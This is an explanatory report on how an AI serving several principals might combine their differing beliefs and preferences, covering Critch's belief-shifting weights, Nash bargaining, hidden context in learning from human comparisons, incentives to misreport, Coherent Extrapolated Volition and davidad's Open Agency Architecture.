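The AI can reasonably trust Ben's forecast less after three wet summers. But if it changed only its forecast and kept giving the two people's tastes equal weight, it would put the chance of another wet summer at about 57% and still plant barley. It switches to beans because Ada's wishes now count for more. They also count eight times as much as Ben's when it chooses a colour for the barn, which has nothing to do with rain.

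Luck can also shift the weights a lot. Suppose the true chance of a wet summer is 45%, which makes Ada's and Ben's forecasts almost equally good. After 25 summers, there is a better than even chance that one of them has at least eight times the other's weight. The weights settle down if both people learn from the weather, because their predictions grow closer and the weights move only when the predictions differ. Someone who learns slowly or not at all can lose nearly all influence. In the long run, the AI may serve one person almost exclusively, although neither was a dictator at the start.

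Critch offers two ways to understand the shifting weights. The first treats them as the result of a bet, so Alice gets the cake because she won. The second assumes that either Alice is right about the world and her utility *ought* to be pursued, or Bob is right and his ought to be, so evidence about the world is also evidence about what is morally right. Critch calls this second reading a bit unnatural and notes that many people consider it a mistake to mix "is" and "ought" in this way. He adds that it might explain why some people feel they can answer moral questions by observing the world.

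Reading the policy as a bet is more convincing. A red cake is evidence about Alice's forecast, not about how much cake she deserves. If she has any claim to the whole cake, it is because Bob agreed to the policy.

### The case for the shifting weights

The main argument for Critch's policy is that both principals want it when they choose. Each can expect 27 under it, compared with 20 under fixed weights. Both also expect to gain influence. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that her weight will rise to 0.9 and a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.1, so she expects it to average 0.82, and Bob expects the same for himself. These expectations make the policy easy to agree to, but they are also a reason for caution, because Alice and Bob can't both be right.

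This matters most if the alternative to sharing an AI is worse. Critch and Russell hope that office teams, families and groups of companies or nations will share systems, and they argue that people are more likely to do so if the shared system appeals more to each of them. For nations that would otherwise race to build powerful AI, a policy that wastes some of the possible benefits could be much better than no agreement.

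The policy also avoids having somebody decide whose beliefs are reasonable, as the earlier rules required. It relies on the observations instead. Moreover, a robot that refuses to bet may not prevent the bet. If it cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob can still bet their halves against each other, and each will again expect 27. The robot's refusal matters only when its principals can't make the bet themselves, for instance because only the AI can carry out the decisions at stake.

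Someone who thinks that no subjective probability can be wrong has a further reason to accept the policy. The economist Yves Sprumont points out in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences* (2018) that dropping the Pareto principle is dangerous on that view.

### The case against

The cake example favours Critch because Alice and Bob bet only their own cake and understand the bet. Governments that share an AI would be betting with their citizens' interests, and parents who share a household robot would be betting partly with their children's. Like the savers whose fund managers bet against each other, the citizens and children haven't agreed to the bet, and a government's expectation of winning doesn't make up for its citizens' losses.

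It is also strange for accurate predictions to earn someone power over unrelated decisions. The person with better access to data will usually predict better and so gain influence over every decision the AI makes, whether or not the data are relevant to it. Ben might reasonably say that he wanted the AI to learn from his mistakes about the weather, and never thought he was betting the barn. Critch could reply that Ben knew the policy when he accepted it. That is true in the model, but the owners of a real system may not realise that a rule for combining their preferences commits them to bets.

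If something happens that Ben thought impossible, his weight falls to zero and never recovers. People often say they are certain when they mean they are fairly sure, so a designer who takes them literally could end up giving no weight to someone who had only overstated their confidence.

A designer who finds these objections convincing can pool the principals' forecasts and keep the weights on their tastes fixed. The robot would then cut the cake in half. But the designer would be overruling what both principals want when they choose, and they may decline to share the robot.

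### Setting the weights by bargaining

Critch's theorem doesn't determine which starting weights to use. A policy that serves only Alice is Pareto optimal, but Bob has no reason to accept it. Critch suggests looking at each principal's fallback, which is what they expect to get if there is no deal. Any agreement must offer each of them at least that much according to their own beliefs.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing among such agreements by picking the one with the largest product of the two people's gains over their fallbacks. If no deal means no cake for either person, the betting policy scores 27 × 27 = 729. The policy with expected utilities of 29 for Alice and 18 for Bob scores 522, and halving the cake scores 400. Doubling all of Bob's utilities would double every score but leave the ranking unchanged, so unlike the weighted sum, this method doesn't need a common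 unit for the two people's utilities.

A person with a stronger fallback gets a better deal. Suppose Alice thinks she has an 80% chance of getting the whole cake without a deal, a prospect worth 24 to her, while Bob expects nothing. The betting policy now scores 3 × 27 = 81, and the policy that favours Alice scores 5 × 18 = 90. A mixture does slightly better. If the robot uses the betting policy with probability 25% and the other policy with probability 75%, Alice expects 28.5 and Bob expects 20.25, for a score of about 91.

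This mixture corresponds to a starting weight of 9/11 for Alice, but the weight alone doesn't identify it, because at 9/11 the robot is indifferent between the two policies and any mixture of them. Critch lists this as a limitation, since his formula guarantees only a point on the right edge of the polygon. He suggests changing the principals' utilities very slightly so that the edge curves and each pair of weights determines one point.

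Different beliefs can also prevent a deal. Suppose Alice and Bob each think they have a 95% chance of getting the whole cake if the talks fail. Each has a fallback of 28.5, and no policy gives both that much. They walk away, although at least one will end up with much less than 28.5. Two nations that are each confident of winning an AI race are in this position, and a better rule for sharing the AI won't help them unless their confidence changes. Principals may also exaggerate their fallbacks to get more weight.

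Nash measured everyone's gains from a single outcome, the failure of the talks. Sprumont adapts Nash's idea to groups without an obvious fallback by measuring each person's gains from their own worst outcome. He sets the utility of that outcome to zero and ranks acts by the product of everyone's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own probabilities. People may have unequal weights, which can depend on the group's beliefs but not on its members' tastes.

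He argues for multiplying utilities because adding them on a scale from 0 to 1 can reverse the group's preferences when the options change. Suppose person 1 has disease A and person 2 has disease B. For their own disease, each assigns utility 0 to no treatment, ½ to a good treatment and 1 to an excellent one. If we add these utilities, a good treatment for A alone is exactly as good as a good treatment for B alone. But if researchers find that an excellent treatment for B is impossible, a good treatment becomes person 2's best possible outcome. Her utility for it rises to 1, and the group now prefers to treat B. Ranking options by the product of utilities avoids this reversal because the ranking doesn't depend on anyone's best outcome.

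In the same example, though, any policy that leaves one person with her worst outcome for certain has a product of zero, so the product ranks treating only A, treating only B and treating neither as equal.

### Trying it in a simple world

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small program that follows Critch's formula. It moves around a grid called FrozenLake, which contains two kinds of goal. Principal 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so each move has a 20% chance of sending the program to the wrong neighbouring square.

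In a run where the ice wasn't slippery, the program headed for goal 2 at first. By the ninth frame, after eight successful moves in a row, it turned towards goal 1. Principal 2 gave eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, and principal 1 gave them 100%, so principal 1's relative weight had grown almost sixfold. In a run on slippery ice, the first move went wrong. Principal 1 had thought this impossible, so their weight dropped to zero and the program went to goal 2.

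Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing principal's expectations as each run went on. At each step, they simulated the rest of the run 100 times using the loser's beliefs. On the firm ice, principal 2 remained optimistic until frame 9, when the program turned and their expectations fell sharply. On the slippery ice, principal 1 knew at once that the program would never reach goal 1.

These runs confirm that the program behaves as the theorem predicts, but they show little about how the method would work for real people. NeurIPS published its reviews of the paper in 2018, and one referee asked for more experiments. Another thought that people often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else, and doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough. A third pointed out that the program doesn't do reinforcement learning, despite the paper's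 title, because it receives both models of the world in advance and calculates what to do.

The point about fairness is only partly right. The theorem allows the principals to start with fair weights, and the cake bet is symmetrical when they agree to it. It stops looking fair once the robot has seen the colour and one person gets nothing.

### Holding principals to the bet

Desai and colleagues estimated the loser's expectations because a principal who sees that they are losing the bet may want to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell acknowledge that bets like this make contracts more attractive only if people keep to them afterwards. They also note that real principals usually keep some control over the systems that act for them, which their model leaves out.

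Suppose the cake is red and the robot lets Alice and Bob bargain again, with no cake for anyone if they fail to agree. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30 × 0 = 0, and halving it scores 20 × 20 = 400, so Nash's method now selects halving. If Alice and Bob expect this, their original deal is worth only 20 to each of them. To give them 27 each, the robot has to let them bargain once and then refuse to reopen the deal.

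The economist Takashi Hayashi asks whether there is a moral reason to refuse. In *Consistent updating of social welfare functions* (2011), he argues that a group should take its past into account even if a rational individual wouldn't. He borrows Mark Machina's story about a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. Benjamin loses, reminds her that she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. She tells him he has had his chance.

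Hayashi shows that consistency over time can require changing weights even when people agree about the facts. If people discount the future at different rates and the group adds up their utilities, each person's weight must change every year in proportion to their discount factor. If Ada values each year at 95% of the year before and Ben at 90%, then after ten years Ada's weight relative to Ben's must be 1.7 times what it was. But Hayashi doesn't think past agreement is enough reason to follow a plan, since that would make us slaves of the past. He wants the later judgement to be defensible in its own right.

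Machina's mother has a good defence, because the coin really gave each child an even chance. The robot's defence is weaker, because Alice and Bob each thought they had a 90% chance of getting the cake, and at least one of them was badly wrong. But Bob knew before he agreed that Alice was as confident of red as he was of green, and he still preferred the bet to half a cake.

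## What an AI must know about its principals' reasons

In Critch's model, the principals' beliefs are common knowledge before the machine starts. A real AI has to find out what its principals believe, and often it can observe only their choices.

### Identical choices, opposite reasons

Suppose an AI manages a shared fund for Ada and Ben and can sign one of two contracts. The first pays for a greenhouse if the summer is wet and a boat if it is dry. The second pays for a boat if the summer is wet and a greenhouse if it is dry. Ada and Ben both think a wet summer is 80% likely, and both value the greenhouse at 1 and the boat at 0, so each values the first contract at 0.8 and the second at 0.2.

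Suppose the AI works for Cleo and Dan instead. Cleo has the same belief and tastes as Ada. Dan thinks a wet summer is 20% likely, and he values the boat at 1, the greenhouse at 0, the first contract at 0.8 and the second at 0.2. Both pairs make the same choice and, if asked, report the same strength of preference. But Ada and Ben agree for the same reason, while Cleo and Dan agree because they expect opposite weather and want opposite things.

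The difference matters as soon as the AI gets new information. Given a reliable forecast of a wet summer, Ada and Ben still want the first contract, but Dan now wants the second. The difference also matters before any forecast. An AI that averages beliefs and tastes would sign the first contract for Ada and Ben but be indifferent between the contracts for Cleo and Dan.

One more question would distinguish the pairs, because Dan would choose a boat over a greenhouse if he could have either for certain. In Savage's theory, a person's choices over every possible act reveal her probabilities, so an AI that could ask enough questions would learn the reasons too. But this fails if an outcome may be worth more to someone in one state of the world than in another, as with Ben's bets on a dry summer. The AI would then have to ask him what he believes.

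### Learning from people's comparisons

Developers often train chatbots on comparisons. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people called annotators look at two replies and pick the better one. The developers then fit a model that gives each reply a score s, usually by assuming that people prefer reply a to reply b with probability

e^s(a) ÷ (e^s(a) + e^s(b))

and they train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores.

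Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when preference comparisons depend on something the model never sees, which they call *hidden context*. Their examples include the annotator's identity and the standard she used. An annotator's beliefs also fit the definition. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a reply that advises a gardener to spray her tomatoes, and 40% prefer one that advises against it. The 40% may think the spray doesn't work, or they may know that it works and dislike using chemicals on food. The data are the same in both cases, but a field trial could settle only the first dispute.

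Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the usual method ranks replies by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons a reply wins against the others. The best-fitting scores make each reply's predicted win rate match its actual one, apart from a small adjustment that stops the scores from growing without limit. A reply with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking replies by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

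This ranking can differ from both a majority vote and a sum of utilities. Suppose three annotators value replies A, B and C at 10, 5 and 0, and two others value them at 0, 2 and 1. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so its average win rate is 60%. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so its average is 70%. The trained chatbot favours B, although A has the higher total utility (30 against 19) and would beat B in a vote.

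Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that no other method of learning from comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. They describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose these users are 80% of the total and each loses 1 unit of utility from seeing the information, while the low-income 20% each gain 20. Average utility rises by 3.2. If the low-income students gained only 2 each, it would fall by 0.4. Every user would make the same comparisons in both cases, so no method could use them to determine whether showing the information raises average utility.

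The problem is smaller when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply, independently for each one. In that case, the usual method ranks replies by average utility. Factual disputes rarely work this way. A dispute about tomato spray, for example, affects replies about spraying but not other replies.

Even with perfect information about people's utilities, an AI couldn't infer their reasons. If each annotator judges replies by her own beliefs, averaging their utilities gives the sum from earlier sections that uses each person's own probabilities. That sum favours the first contract as strongly for Cleo and Dan as for Ada and Ben.

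As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested the models on data from the AI company Anthropic, whose annotators had judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The models weren't told which standard applied. In one version, differences between replies explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness data and 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness data. Training on both together reduced the figure to 53%, which correctly indicated that the annotators' judgments depended on information the model lacked.

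The ranges also helped against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. Another version of the new method, which scored each reply by the bottom of its range, did so for 13%. On ordinary prompts, it picked the more helpful reply 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard model.

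This method detects disagreement, but it doesn't show whether people disagree about facts or values. It would also miss the disagreement between Cleo and Dan if it used only their comparison of the two contracts, because they rank the contracts the same way.

### What each rule needs to know

The rules in this report differ a great deal in how much an AI has to learn before it can use them.

| Rule | What the AI needs from its principals |
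|---|---|
| Ordinary Pareto principle | Which option each person prefers |
| Sum of each person's own expected utility | How much each person values every option, in a common unit |
| No-betting Pareto | Which option each person prefers, and how much each would value its result in every state |
| Restricted Pareto | Each person's preferences and exact probabilities |
| Averaging beliefs and tastes | Each person's probabilities, and their tastes in a common unit |
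| Belief-neutral criterion | The same, or tastes without a common unit in the version with no fixed weights |
| Critch's shifting weights | Each person's tastes and their probabilities for everything the AI might observe, after they have exchanged information |
| Geometric pooling | Tastes, and probabilities for states that describe each person's evidence as well as the result |
| Combined tastes with the AI's own forecast | Tastes, and any evidence that would improve the forecast |

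An AI that knows only which options people prefer can apply only the ordinary Pareto principle, which can't tell a spurious agreement from a genuine one. To apply no-betting Pareto, it also needs to know people's tastes, but nothing more. Ada and Ben's agreement passes the no-betting test, while Cleo and Dan's fails because no shared probability would make both of them prefer the first contract.

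Probabilities aren't always enough either, as the urn example showed, so an AI that wants a good forecast also has to ask what evidence people have seen.

### Reasons to misreport

People may gain by misreporting their beliefs to an AI that asks for them. Suppose Alice thinks the cake is 60% likely to be red, Bob thinks it is 10% likely, and the robot follows Critch's formula with equal starting weights. The table gives the scores, leaving out a common factor of one half, for giving the whole cake to Alice, giving each person half, and giving the whole cake to Bob, in that order.

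| Alice reports | Scores if red | Scores if green | What the robot does | Alice really expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% red (honest) | 18, 14, 3 | 12, 26, 27 | Red: all to Alice. Green: all to Bob | 18 |
| 50% red | 15, 12, 3 | 15, 28, 27 | Red: all to Alice. Green: half each | 26 |

If Alice claims to be less sure of red than she is, she gets half of a green cake and still gets all of a red one. Under her real belief, she now expects 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26, while Bob's expectation falls from 27 to 18. Any claimed probability of red between 20% and 55% has the same effect, so Alice needs only a rough idea of Bob's belief. Below 20%, she would have to share the red cake too.

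The formula gives each person more weight in the states they say are likely. Alice has more weight than she needs if the cake is red, so she loses nothing by overstating the chance of green to shift some of her weight there. She couldn't do this if her belief were common knowledge, as Critch and Russell assume, but then the AI would not need to ask her what she believes.

A robot that pools forecasts and keeps the weights on tastes fixed would halve the cake whatever its colour, so Alice would gain nothing by lying. But pooling gives people a reason to lie when the AI has to act before it learns the state. In the field example, Ada puts the chance of a wet summer at 60% and Ben puts it at 30%. An AI that averages their forecasts and weights their tastes equally plants barley, which is worth 4.4 to Ada by her own forecast. If she claims to be certain of a wet summer, the average rises from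 45% to 65%. Pasture then scores 11 and barley 10.85, so the AI keeps the pasture, which is worth 5 to her. Ben gets 6 from the pasture, but he expects 8.5 from barley.

Ada exaggerates her forecast and Alice tones hers down, so an AI can't correct for lying by always adjusting reports in the same direction. The two rules also differ in whether a lie can reduce the liar's later weight. Under Critch's formula, Ada would lose all her weight after a single dry summer if she claimed to be certain. Under averaging with fixed weights, she would keep her weight and could make the same claim every year.

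People who only compare outputs can misreport as well. In the example with three replies, two of the annotators who like A best could falsely say they prefer C to B. B's average win rate would then fall to 50%, and A would come first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this weakness of the Borda count is well known in voting theory.

Critch lists misreporting among the problems his work leaves open and refers to a large economic literature on procedures that give people a reason to report honestly. He also expects that machines will have to learn people's utilities, and probably their beliefs, rather than be given them in writing. One approach he cites treats this as a game in which a person and a robot both want to satisfy the person's preferences, which the robot infers from her behavior. Because they share this goal, she has every reason to teach it well. With two principals,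 however, each might teach the robot whatever would get them more cake.

### What sharing evidence can change

Suppose, as in the original bet, that Alice reports a 90% chance that the cake is red and Bob reports 10%. They could have come to disagree in two simple ways.

In one, both started at 50%. Alice then saw a clue that is nine times as likely if the cake is red, and Bob saw a separate clue that is nine times as likely if it is green. If they share their clues, the clues cancel out and both return to 50%. The bet is then worth 15 to each, while half the cake is worth 20, so they no longer want to bet. They agreed to bet only because neither knew what the other had seen.

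In the other, neither has seen anything, and they started with different probabilities. Suppose they both now see a clue that is nine times as likely if the cake is red. Alice's odds on red go from 9:1 to 81:1, or about 99%, and Bob's go from 1:9 to 1:1, or 50%. Alice's odds were 81 times Bob's before the clue, and they still are. Any evidence that both interpret the same way multiplies both odds by the same number, so it never changes this ratio. Very strong evidence can still make the disagreement unimportant. A clue 10,000 times as likely if the cake is red would leave both of them more than 99.9% sure that it is red. But if they also disagree about what the clue means, even a large amount of evidence may not bring them together.

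The reports are 90% and 10% in both cases, so the AI can't tell from the numbers which kind of disagreement it faces. It has to ask what Alice and Bob have seen, and it should ask before offering them a bet. If each takes the other's confidence at face value, each expects 27 from the bet but only 20 once they have shared what they have seen, so they have a reason to bet before they talk.

To help people share information, Critch suggests that each person could state how their beliefs would depend on the other's. The machine could then look for a pair of beliefs that neither person wants to change. He notes that there may be several such pairs but doesn't say how to choose among them.

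### What people would want if they knew more

An AI could also try to work out what its principals would choose if they knew the relevant facts. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces this idea with the example of Fred, who must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky argues that Fred really wants the box with the diamond, and that someone who knows where the diamond is and hands him box A isn't helping him.

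The full proposal applies this to all of humanity. A very powerful AI would model what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. The extra knowledge includes whatever the AI knows, such as which box holds the diamond.

This restores shared beliefs whenever the AI knows the disputed fact. If the AI knew who would win the duel, or how the bridge would affect the old way of life, the spurious agreement in each case would end. Any remaining disagreement would be about tastes, and Harsanyi's weighted sum could handle it.

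When the AI doesn't know the answer, it can give Ada and Ben all its weather records, but they may still disagree if they started with different probabilities, just as Alice and Bob may after seeing the clue. Thinking for longer would correct mistakes in reasoning, and growing up together might bring their views closer, but neither guarantees that they will agree on a forecast. The AI could give them both its own probabilities, but that would replace their judgement with its own rather than just tell them facts.

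Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where the AI can't predict what someone's extrapolated self would want, and he thinks the AI should then leave people's options open. He measures agreement by how many people share a wish, how strongly they hold it and how firmly anyone opposes it, but not by their reasons. So if the extrapolated Cleo and Dan still disagreed about the summer, their shared preference for the first contract would count as agreement. He requires much more agreement for the AI to steer people towards something specific than to prevent something, which reduces the harm that a spurious agreement could do. But he added before publishing that he already regarded these rules as provisional.

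Yudkowsky is much more cautious about people who try this with one another. He thinks a friend shouldn't go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his answer. Today's AI systems can't model anyone's extrapolated wishes reliably, so a similar limit seems sensible for them. An AI could tell Dan about the forecast and ask him again which contract he wants.

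### Formal bargaining among stakeholders

Some designs for advanced AI would have the people affected bargain over what the system does. The researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, outlined one in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2022. He later added a note saying that the draft was largely outdated. LessWrong's page *Open Agency Architecture* refers readers to a 2024 programme thesis from ARIA, a British research funding agency, for the most up-to-date version.

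The 2022 design separates facts from values from the start. AI systems would build a formal model of the world from scientific data, and people would check it. Other AI systems would help the *stakeholders*, the people with a say in the outcome, express what they want in the model's language. Further systems would search for policies that do well under different weightings of these preferences. A "bargaining solver" would then calculate each policy's utility to each stakeholder and pick a Pareto-optimal compromise. The stakeholders would decide whether to deploy that policy, for example by a weighted majority vote.

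The stakeholders contribute their beliefs about the facts by reviewing the world model. A record of changes would show which parts each of them had reviewed, where they defer to one another and where they "agree to disagree". The model needn't use a single set of probabilities. davidad describes it as a large class of models, and the system would test each policy against pessimistic simulations drawn from that class.

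The outline doesn't specify what the bargaining solver should do when a stakeholder rejects part of the model. If it calculated everyone's utility with the shared model, it would halve the cake, even though Alice and Bob would both rather bet. If it used each stakeholder's own beliefs, it would choose the bet. A reply under the post suggests starting with much simpler worlds, with forecasters modelling what each action leads to and a broader group of stakeholders saying how much they value each outcome. Alice and Bob's opinions about the colour of the cake would then count only if they were among the forecasters.
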